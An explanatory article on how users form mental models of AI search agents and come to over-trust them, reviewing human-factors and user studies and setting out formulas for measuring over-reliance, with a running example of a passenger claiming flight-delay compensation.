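# How people misunderstand AI search agents and trust them too much

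## What a search agent does that a search engine does not

A search agent is an AI system that answers a request by planning steps, running searches, reading pages and deciding what to do next. Some search agents also act on websites by filling in forms, sending messages or placing orders. The search engine, which ranks pages, and the chatbot, which writes an answer, are older tools. People now use all three through much the same text box, and many have expectations from years of using search engines, some of which don't hold for agents. Research on this problem draws on human factors, a field that has long studied how pilots and plant operators work with automatic equipment, and on newer studies of how people use language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text.

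### One question, three systems

A passenger's flight arrives four hours late, and she wants to know whether the delay entitles her to compensation. Suppose that the answer depends on where she flew, which airline operated the plane and why it was late. (The case is invented, and nothing below turns on any country's actual rules.)

The passenger tries a search engine first. She types a few words, and the engine compares them with an index of pages and ranks the matches. Google's PageRank method, which dates from 1998, judges pages by the links between them, according to *In Search of Better Search* in Communications of the ACM. She gets a list of links to the airline's own page, a regulator's page, a firm that pursues claims for a fee, and a forum thread. Advertising and websites' efforts to climb the ranking both affect what she sees first. She then has to open two or three pages, notice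 that the claims firm is more encouraging than the airline, work out which rules apply to her trip, and request the money herself if she wants it.

Next she asks a chatbot. The first version of ChatGPT wrote from its training data alone, but chatbots now commonly use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches for relevant pages, cuts them into passages and gives the passages closest to the question to a language model, which writes an answer. The passenger reads one paragraph with a few links. The system has chosen the pages, the passages and one interpretation of the rules, and she doesn't see the pages it left out. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM that users give up some agency this way and may not know what an answer omits. The links can also mislead her. In the same article, Maarten de Rijke of the University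 of Amsterdam points out that models often write first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. But the chatbot only gives her text, and she still decides what to do next.

Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, calls a system agentic if a language model can influence what the system does next. The model's output then gives the user text to read and also instructs the surrounding software to do things such as run a search, open a page or fill in a box. Suppose a passenger asks an agent to find out whether she can get compensation for Tuesday's delay, and to put in the claim if so. The table follows that request through a plausible agent, though products differ in what they display.

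| Step | What the agent settles | What the passenger can see |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Which flight she means, if her email shows two on Tuesday | A question back to her, or nothing |
| Plan | The sub-questions: which rules apply, how late she was, why, and by when she must claim | Perhaps a short outline |
| Search | The wording and number of queries, and the tool for each | A line of commentary |
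| Read and discard | Which results to open and which to drop | The names of some pages it opened |
| Resolve conflicts | Whether to follow the airline or the regulator on what counts as the airline's fault | One conclusion |
| Continue or stop | Whether the evidence is good enough | That it is still working |
| Answer | What to include and how firmly to word it | The text and its links |
| Act | What to enter in the claim form | A request for approval, if the product makes one |

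An agent can return to earlier steps as it learns more. If a page shows that a partner airline operated the flight, for example, the agent may go back and revise its plan. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which the company now marks as outdated, said that the agent planned dynamically and chose its own tools, so it could approach the same task differently on different runs. A passenger who asks the same question twice may therefore get answers based on different pages, with no sign that anything has changed.

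Her request also left open choices that change the result, so the agent had to make them. Early choices matter most here, because if the agent picks the wrong Tuesday flight, it can do every later step correctly and still produce a worthless claim.

Alglave uses the example of a grandmother renewing her passport through an agent to distinguish the model from the software around it. The model proposes a plan or a tool. Other components fetch the guidance on photographs, save her place when the doorbell rings, fill in the form and file it. If an agent reports that it has sent a claim to an airline, the model wrote that report, but other components are responsible for sending the claim. The report alone is therefore weak evidence that the airline has received anything.

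### Search habits that stop working

A page of search results lets readers see disagreement between sources for themselves. The passenger saw the airline's page directly above or below the claims firm's, and could tell from the contrast that the matter was open. An agent that reads both pages and follows one gives a single conclusion, so the reader doesn't learn of the disagreement unless the answer mentions it. Marti Hearst of the University of California, Berkeley, sees an advantage in AI summaries that appear beside ordinary links, because readers can check them. That works for a summary of one search, but less well when the agent has run a dozen, each with its own list of results.

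Because the passenger chose among the sources herself, she also knew what she had skipped: she had read three pages out of ten, and one of the three came from someone with something to sell. With an agent's answer, she gets links to the pages the agent kept. She can open them all to check whether they support the answer, but she can't learn from them what the agent passed over, or whether a page it dropped would have changed the outcome.

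A search agent can act on what it finds, so it is a mistake to assume that using one to look something up changes nothing. A bad search wastes a few minutes, but a bad agent run can file a claim for the wrong flight in the passenger's name. OpenAI described its 2025 agent as the first release that let users ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web, and trained it to ask permission before steps with real-world consequences, such as purchases. Such requests are useful, but they come late. The agent asks the passenger to approve submitting a finished form, when the mistake may lie in a guess it made several steps earlier.

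### Search agents in use in late 2026

Google and OpenAI both offer search agents inside products that people already used for other things. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) reports that AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search, has more than one billion monthly users. It also announces "information agents", which run in the background around the clock. A user looking for a flat lists her requirements, and the agent keeps scanning and notifies her when a listing fits. According to gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, Google has explained that these agents break a question down, make a plan, and work out which changes to watch for and which tools they need. They began reaching AI Ultra subscribers in June, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). Google described a more limited role for Search in bookings, where it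 gathers prices and availability, then links to a provider so the user can finish the booking there. In a few categories, such as home repair and pet care, the user can ask Google to telephone businesses for her.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, in July 2026. Users can follow the agent's progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions, according to the release notes (OpenAI, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that Work took over the functions of Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI discontinued the day Work launched, and that it can stay on one project for hours without ongoing supervision. In September the company added "dots". OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page, describes them as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer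 and access to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI intends them for tasks that include making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The billion-user totals count everyone who uses AI Mode or ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how many people use agents, several of which launched only for paying subscribers.

The three kinds of system are getting harder to tell apart. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, reports that traditional Search, AI Mode and AI Overviews (the summaries that Google places among its search results) are becoming one product. In ChatGPT, Chat and Work are neighbouring tabs, but Work can fill in forms and send messages in a user's open Chrome tabs, while Chat can only read them (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Willison (2026), in *Understanding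 ChatGPT Work*, found the product "extraordinarily confusing" and OpenAI's advice on when to use each tab almost entirely useless. He writes about such tools regularly and still needed extensive experiments to work out the difference, which most users will not run.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. It need not be detailed. A driver who knows nothing about tyres can still predict that the car will take longer to stop in the rain. Someone who pictures a search agent as a fast search engine will expect it to have weighed all the leading results and to do nothing until they click. But the agent may not have weighed them all, and it may act before the user clicks.

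The passenger's mental model affects her trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The "agent" can be a person or a machine, and the review includes information retrieval among the fields that use automation. Reliance is a behaviour: accepting or acting on what the system produces. According to Lee and See, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as time, effort and circumstances allow. So the passenger may distrust the agent and send its claim anyway because the deadline is tonight. She may also trust it but fill in the form by hand because explaining her case would take longer. Using a trust questionnaire to predict her behaviour would give the wrong answer in both cases.

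Over-trust is trust greater than the system's reliability on a particular task warrants. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. For example, an agent might be excellent at finding the right regulation but poor at working out from an email which flight was late. A passenger who trusts it equally on both tasks will be too suspicious of the regulation it finds or too trusting of its answer about the flight, even if that level of trust is sensible on average.

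Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or unsuitable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is an act, not a feeling, and includes handing over a task that one should have kept. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. According to the paper, people seldom over-rely on purpose.

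Older research calls this "misuse", which causes confusion because most people now take "misuse of AI" to mean malicious use. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. By misuse they meant over-reliance, not malice, and they included the lapses in monitoring and biased decisions that can result. In an example from Lee and See, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* meant no harm, but they did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

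Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects human performance. It can encourage both misuse and disuse, so a company that blames its users for not checking may be partly responsible.

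Appropriate reliance means accepting good outputs and rejecting bad ones. Lee and See would achieve this through trust that matches what the system can do, which is a different aim from making people more suspicious. A passenger who rejects everything an agent tells her will never over-rely on it, but she will also never claim money it correctly told her she could have. Any measure of appropriate reliance therefore has to count both accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones.

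### What users misjudge

Users of search agents can be wrong about how sure the agent is, how it reached its answer, and how much of the process they control.

It is hard to tell from a written answer how certain its claims are. The paragraph about the passenger's claim may sound equally firm whether every source agreed or the agent picked one side of a dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that current models tend to write fluent, confident text and cannot reliably express uncertainty. On a results page, the passenger could at least compare the sources herself.

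Many agents display something while they work, which makes their reasoning look easier to judge than it is. OpenAI promised in 2025 that an on-screen narration would let users see exactly what ChatGPT was doing. But a line reporting that the agent has opened the regulator's page does not explain why it ignored the airline's. And if models often look for evidence after they have written the answer, as de Rijke contends, the links they provide do not show how they reached it.

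A product's promises and its user's position can differ most over control. OpenAI assured users in the same launch post that they were always in control, and in one sense they were, because they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop it. But the passenger can only interrupt what she notices, and she didn't choose the queries, the pages to discard or the flight. Her share of the decisions can also change. OpenAI wrote in that post that it would continue to adjust how much oversight the agent required from its user, so an update can remove a question the passenger had come to count on.

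## What people believe about search agents, and how to find out

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. A designer may suspect that the passenger thinks of her agent as a fast search engine, but the passenger may never have put her mental model into words, and asking about it can prompt her to make one up on the spot. Researchers therefore use indirect methods, which can give different answers for the same person.

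### Ways of drawing out a mental model

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for studying mental models into four families. Interviews and open-ended written questions let the researcher guide participants. Thinking aloud and "teach-back", in which participants explain the system as if to a learner, give participants more control. Comprehension scales and prediction tests collect structured judgments. Drawing and card sorting produce an object for the researcher to interpret. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare across studies. The group is organising a workshop on this problem, so the field has not settled it.

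Some studies also ask people to rate their expectations before and after using a system. The table shows five common methods applied to the passenger's claim.

| Method | A task for the passenger | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Explain where the agent's answer came from | Beliefs she can't put into words; she may also invent a tidy account because someone asked |
| Thinking aloud | Say what she is thinking while the agent works | Whatever she does from habit; talking may also make her more careful than usual |
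| Drawing | Sketch herself, the agent and the airline's page, with arrows between them | The order of events, and how sure she is of each arrow |
| Ratings before and after | Score the agent's skill from 1 to 7, twice | How she thinks it works, and why her score changed |
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do if the airline and the regulator disagree | Her reasons, since she can guess right with a wrong model |

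Asking people to predict what an agent will do comes closest to how they use a mental model. It also reveals specific beliefs that a general interview would miss. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. That user may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. Asking "How does the agent work?" would probably not reveal this belief, but asking "Will it open this file?" would.

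Prediction tests are harder to score for agents, though, because the same agent can act differently each time it runs. A passenger who predicts that it will consult the regulator could be right on one run but not the next, even if her mental model stays the same. A fairer test would run the agent many times and ask her how often she expects each outcome.

### Sixteen regular users of chat search

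*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of people's beliefs about chatbot search, combining interviews, thinking aloud and ratings. The 16 participants had regularly used chatbots for search over the previous year. Each joined a recorded online call, with a 15-minute interview before and after four search tasks: substituting a recipe ingredient, exploring an art movement, choosing an email service and identifying a mushroom. They could also use other search tools, as they would at home.

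The researchers built four chat interfaces, one for each task, that all used the same GPT-4 model and could search the web. The plainest gave only an answer. The second added links to sources, the third also showed the query the software had made from the user's words, and the most transparent added a yes-or-no line headed "Is response in source documents?"

Nearly all participants mentioned a language model, data from the internet and their own question as parts of such a system. But 11 of the 16 were unclear about how these combine to produce an answer, and many called the system a "black box". Their descriptions also changed when they went from discussing chatbots in general to discussing a particular search. One participant had heard that the system calculates which word is likely to come next, but then explained that it "finds some corresponding resources in this database" and assembles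 a response. An interview alone might have recorded only the first description, which sounds well informed.

Degachi and colleagues treat the statistical model and the database as contradictory notions. That seems slightly harsh, because their own interfaces did search for pages before writing, so it was partly right to describe them as searching and then assembling an answer. That description was wrong for chatbots that worked offline, as most did at the time, and few participants knew which kind they were using. More seriously, few could use their general account to explain why they got a particular answer. For example, knowing that a model predicts words would not help the passenger work out whether her agent had opened the regulator's page.

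Six participants compared the system to a person, such as an entry-level assistant whose work needs double-checking, a coworker or a salesman. They said it wanted to please and therefore oversold its abilities. More participants compared it to other software, including autocomplete and older rule-based chatbots. Some considered it a more powerful search engine, while others thought the two could not be compared.

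Participants noticed and liked the source links most, yet most didn't realize from them that the system had searched online. Some had come across chatbots that invented links or attached sources after writing, so they weren't sure what these links were for. Three participants who already knew more about such systems made the connection, two of them from the links and the rewritten query together. The researchers had included the rewritten query to show that the system took earlier turns of the conversation into account, but participants mostly saw it as a handy search to repeat elsewhere, so designers can't assume that users will understand a cue as intended.

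Many participants voiced distrust. They brought up trust and distrust about equally often, but expressed distrust more strongly. A surprising answer made them suspicious even when it was correct and they knew little about the topic. Satisfaction averaged 5.0 out of 7 for the plainest interface, then 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 as the researchers added transparency features. The researchers suggest that transparency may have made errors easier to see. However, every participant used the four interfaces in this order, so fatigue or a run of disappointing answers could also have lowered satisfaction.

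The participants came from the researchers' own network. They rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and all 14 who gave their details had a master's degree or a doctorate. The share who were unclear about the mechanism therefore can't be generalized to the public, though people with less technical knowledge are unlikely to explain it better. The GPT-4 version dates from early 2024, when chat search with web access was still new, and users may since have learned that chatbots go online. The interfaces answered one message at a time and did not take the initiative, so we can't tell from the study what people believe about an agent that keeps working on its own.

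Many people outside this group also hold the database idea. In a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans, 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

### Ideas borrowed from search engines

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the sidebar of the Edge browser. The students had used other conversational AI but not Copilot. They thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend trip to a city.

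The students most often saw Copilot as a search engine that ran a web search on their prompt and summarised the results. This was close to the truth, since Copilot did base its answers on a Bing search. They filled in the details from what they knew about search engines. They widely agreed that Copilot chose its results by popularity, but they used "popularity" to mean a high search ranking, the number of clicks, or how often a statement appeared across sources. Several wondered whether companies could pay to appear among the links, as they do on a search results page.

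However, the students did not type as if they were using a search engine. Many thought it best to give Copilot as much information as possible. Others split their request into short prompts because they believed long ones lose details, and some phrased their questions as they would to a person. One student described using it as "a conversation, like if there was a person in front of me". When an answer disappointed them, students often blamed their own wording. None asked Copilot how it had produced a response.

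Students tended to think that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as the sources hadn't changed. This belief could cause trouble with an agent. A passenger who holds it might ask about her claim again, get a different answer, and conclude that the rules have changed.

Parts of the study may have encouraged the students to describe Copilot as a search engine. Before the tasks, the interviewer asked Copilot about the day's weather to show that it had current information. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". Some interview questions, including one about why Copilot had chosen the linked websites, came from earlier research on internet search. The students readily explained Copilot in terms of search, but it is hard to say how many would have done so without these prompts. They were also young, averaging 25, and 17 of the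 20 were women.

### How a search bar, a chat window or a video changes beliefs

Page layout, like status text, may affect what kind of system people think they are using. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) asked 345 students on an online MBA course to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Each student saw the same products on an ordinary results page, in an AI-written summary or in a simulated chat, then ticked the roles the system seemed to play. The researchers used these answers to sort the students into three groups, those who saw the system mainly as a tool, an assistant or an advisor.

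Of those who saw the results page, 48% fell into the tool group and 17% into the advisor group. Of those who saw the chat, 31% fell into the advisor group and 48% into the assistant group. The interface clearly affected which role people gave the system, but it did not fully determine it. Most people in the assistant group also ticked "tool", and some of those who saw the chat still regarded the system purely as a tool. Participants looked at fixed mock-ups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a week of real use. It also didn't measure beliefs about how the system works, and someone might call a system an advisor and still think that it looks everything up in a database.

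What people hear about AI can also affect what they believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed a fourth group no video. The 470 participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4 in the other groups. But participants who saw the tool video reported trusting the models' output more than those who saw the companion video.

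Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each participant answered eight factual questions using ready-made replies from an invented chatbot, half of them incorrect. The companion video again raised beliefs about mental capacities, but participants agreed with the chatbot on roughly three-quarters of the questions whichever video they had seen. The video made a difference only when replies contradicted themselves. All groups agreed with these replies less often, but the drop was largest among those who had seen the machine video, who agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% overall. A short video can evidently change what people say a chatbot is, but it has only a narrow effect on whether they accept its answers.

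### Whether a better mental model improves behaviour

Designers often hope that users who understand a system will supervise it better, and safety research gives some support for this. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely. Rismani and colleagues tested whether the same holds for an AI writing assistant.

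They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. Half had first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half had watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model produced a longer list of suggestions, which the software filtered before displaying it. The researchers had set up the assistant to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

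In a quiz, 79% of the people who had watched the longer video knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others. Those who had watched it also tended to find the assistant easier to use. But their letters contained more errors, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On average, 23% of the suggestions they accepted contained a planted mistake, compared with 15% in the other group.

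Rismani and colleagues suggest that participants may have over-trusted the system because they took an explanation of how it works as a sign that it works well. The filtering may have contributed, since people who hear that software filters the suggestions may assume that it removes the bad ones. Alternatively, participants who understood the system may have paid more attention to content than to spelling.

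The result is too weak to establish that explanations generally backfire. The difference between 23% and 15% was not statistically significant. The groups did differ significantly in accepted mistakes per word of the letter, but the researchers ran that analysis only after seeing the unexpected errors, and the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for native language. Two-thirds of the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the long-video group. In an eight-person pilot, by contrast, those who learned how the system worked accepted half as large a share of flawed suggestions as the others did. The longer video may also have tired people. A fifth of those who watched it wrongly answered an easy question about whether the assistant used AI at all, while everyone in the other group answered correctly.

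Still, the experiment counts against the idea that knowing more makes people more careful. People who watched the longer video did not edit the suggestions more or steer the assistant more often, and independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone were similar for both groups. The kind of knowledge probably matters. Understanding cruise control can help a driver know when to step in, but knowing that a language model writes the suggestions does not help a writer find which of the five contains the mistake. Similarly, the passenger might gain more from learning that her agent sometimes picks the wrong flight out of an email than from a lesson on how language models predict words, though none of these experiments compared the two.

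### How far the search-engine idea holds

There is decent evidence that many people borrow from search when they explain where an AI system's answers come from, but only thin evidence that they treat agents as search engines in other ways. The students who used Copilot, for example, talked about rankings, clicks and paid placement. This is unsurprising, since searching for information is Americans' main use of chatbots, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. But the same students wrote prompts as if to a person, and the regular users whom Degachi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a search engine was a fair comparison. Most people seem to hold several ideas of what an agent is at once and use whichever suits the question. A designer who plans only for search habits will overlook users who expect an assistant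 that knows what they meant.

These studies mostly concern chatbots and AI summaries rather than agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on people trying agents for the first time. With few clear cues in advance, they formed their mental models by seeing what happened, and this later contributed to problems with trust and control. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task. This habit seems to come more from conversation, where one can always add the next step, than from search. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep the agent on track. Even after some trial and error, participants' ideas of what an agent could do remained incomplete and tied to the task they had just tried.

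People also don't say that they trust these systems blindly. Pew Research Center found that among Americans who have seen AI summaries in search results, 53% have at least some trust in them, but only 6% trust them a lot, and 46% have little or no trust. But people may be less cautious than they say. The students in the Copilot study commonly said they would check anything with real-world consequences, yet a citation usually satisfied them, and most saw no need to open it.

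## How to measure over-reliance

To measure how much people over-rely on a search agent, researchers have to watch what people do with its answers and know in advance which answers are wrong. Asking people how careful they are won't measure it. Small choices in how researchers run and score the test can produce very different numbers for the same behaviour.

### Running a test

The researcher first chooses tasks where people can judge an answer but can't easily find it alone, since someone who already knows the answer doesn't need to rely on the AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most couldn't have solved the problems themselves.

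The researcher also needs some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. They showed each of 199 participants three right answers and three wrong ones from a chatbot, and randomized which questions got the wrong answers so that a hard question would not look like a persuasive error. Anyone who reuses the questions has to check the answers again, because facts can go out of date. Suriname was the right answer to the forest question during the experiment, but Guyana has since overtaken it.

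Where possible, participants answer each question themselves before they see the AI's answer. The passenger, for example, would say whether she thinks the airline owes her money, and how sure she is, before the agent replies. Without her first answer, researchers can't tell whether the agent misled her or she was already wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, and 20 of them used this order.

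Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes how they behave. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) warns that people who have already worked on a question may be harder to mislead, but may also cling to their first answer when the AI is right. But people often turn to a search agent because they have no answer yet. The paper suggests instead collecting answers from people working without AI and using them to estimate what participants would have answered without it.

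The researcher then shows the person the agent's output and records whether she accepts it, whether she checks it, how confident she is and how long she takes. Logging whether people check the output is better than asking them. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record every page participants visited, because earlier work had relied on self-reports and got noisy data. Their logs also distinguished web searches from questions to a second chatbot. Time is harder to interpret, since a person may pause to read carefully or to take a phone call.

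Acceptance needs a precise definition, because people can doubt an output without changing what they do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated teaching videos also judged an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so their judgments of the AI's output did not reliably predict whether they would revise. They also caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. The size of the planted errors can therefore affect how careful users appear, and researchers should report it.

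### The formulas

The simplest measure is how often people's final answers match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction. It also uses a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so a high score may be good or bad. Of the measures below, only weight of advice shares this limitation.

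| Measure | Formula | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown | 0% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown | 0% |
| False trust | Wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 0% |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) | Depends on the advice |
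| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was correct | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong | 100% |

Researchers should report the first two separately, because a combined score can rise while over-reliance stays the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants overrode its advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

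Weight of advice suits questions with numerical answers. Suppose the passenger expects €200, the agent tells her €400, and she settles on €350. She has moved €150 of the €200 between her estimate and the agent's, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A score of 0 means she ignored the agent, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The formula divides by zero if her first estimate matches the agent's, and it can produce extreme values if the two are close. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, so anyone who copies it from there needs to invert it.

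### The same user in two tests

False trust, the chance that an answer the user accepted is wrong, is an intuitive measure, but it depends heavily on how many wrong answers the researcher includes. Suppose a user who accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones takes two tests of 200 answers each.

| | 20 answers wrong | 100 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 171 of 180 | 95 of 100 |
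| Wrong answers she accepts | 12 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| All answers she accepts | 183 | 155 |
| False trust | 12 ÷ 183 = 6.6% | 60 ÷ 155 = 38.7% |
| Her correct judgements | 179 | 135 |
| Correct judgements if she accepted everything | 180 | 100 |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *e* is the share of all answers that are wrong, *a* the share of right answers a person accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers she accepts, then false trust is *eb* ÷ (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*). It falls as errors become rarer, even if *a* and *b* stay the same. A person's false trust can therefore be almost six times as high in one test as in another, even if she is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both. A company that reports false trust of 6.6% for its agent can't claim from these figures alone that its users are more careful than those in a laboratory study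 that reports 38.7%.

The last two rows show a similar problem with overall accuracy. When 20 answers are wrong, the user catches 8 of them but rejects 9 right ones, so she would have scored slightly better by accepting everything. When 100 are wrong, the same habits score much better than accepting everything. Which habits serve her best also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If the passenger rejects a right answer, she may spend ten minutes on the regulator's website, but if she accepts a wrong one, she may lose the claim.

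False trust can be a misleading measure even when the AI's error rate is fixed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Those who saw only the AI's answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones, and their false trust was 47.3%. Another group also saw an argument for each answer, written after the AI had produced the answer. This group accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, but its false trust was lower, at 43.9%, because it also accepted many more of the right ones. A designer who looked only at false trust would prefer the version in which people accepted more errors. Each group had 25 people, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

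### What the first answer adds

Suppose the invented user had answered all 200 questions in the second test herself before seeing the agent's answers, and had got 60% of them right in each half. On the 100 questions where the agent was wrong, she began with 60 right answers, kept 40 and switched to the agent's wrong answer on 20. On the 40 questions she had got wrong, she had already made the same mistake as the agent. She therefore accepted 60 wrong answers, but only 20 of them replaced a right answer of her own. Her relative self-reliance is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. On the 100 questions where the agent was right, she began with 40 wrong answers and corrected 35 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 35 ÷ 40, or 88%.

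Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed this pair of measures, leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This isolates the AI's influence better, but it misses the harm an agent does by confirming a mistake. A passenger who wrongly believes she has no claim may stop looking if her agent tells her the same.

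Studies also use "over-reliance" for different fractions. The invented user accepted 60% of the wrong answers. She gave up 33% (20) of the right answers that the agent contradicted. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 20 answers by all 100 initial disagreements, which makes her over-reliance 20%. All three percentages describe the same behaviour, so readers need to know the denominator before they compare studies.

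Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who received plain AI advice switched to it in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice more often (39%), a difference that only just reached statistical significance, and resisted wrong advice about as often (69%). Each participant saw eight reviews with correct advice and was initially right a little over half the time, so each person's switching score was based on about four reviews.

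### When errors are rare

In the hotel, exam and chatbot experiments, researchers deliberately showed participants wrong AI answers half the time. The AI that judged hotel reviews was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw. Palod and colleagues explain that people who always trust a nearly perfect AI are usually right, so every way of presenting its answers looks good. A high error rate also gives researchers more data on how each participant responds to wrong answers.

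But people may accept a larger share of wrong answers when such answers are rare. The invented user accepted 60% of them in both tests, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably unrealistic. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people searching a set of items for targets missed more of them as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half when targets made up 10% of the items. They were labelling data, but checking an agent's answers for occasional mistakes is a similar task. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a conceptual paper, likewise argues that users who expect frequent errors are better prepared for them. If so, laboratory tests underestimate the share of wrong answers people accept from an agent that is seldom wrong.

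The size of this effect is hard to guess. People grow wary only of errors they notice, and Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback once the main task had begun, so some participants may not have realised how often the AI was wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) addresses part of the question by varying how many errors people see and using participants' bids to measure their use of AI. Its hypotheses were that more errors would reduce use, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce it most.

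A company testing a reliable agent could plant the same errors at several rates, say 5%, 20% and 50%, in different groups. Lower rates require more participants. If each participant answers 20 questions, collecting 200 responses to wrong answers takes 200 people at 5%, because each sees one wrong answer, compared with 20 people at 50%.

Participants in studies also often have less reason to be careful than real users do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with participants' expertise or interests. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gives people some reason to think, but a passenger with several hundred euros at stake has more reason to check.

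### Why trust questionnaires can't replace behaviour

Questionnaires are much cheaper than these tests, but a high trust score does not by itself show over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did tend to follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Some of the rest may reflect people who accept advice despite having reservations about the system, a pattern *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research.

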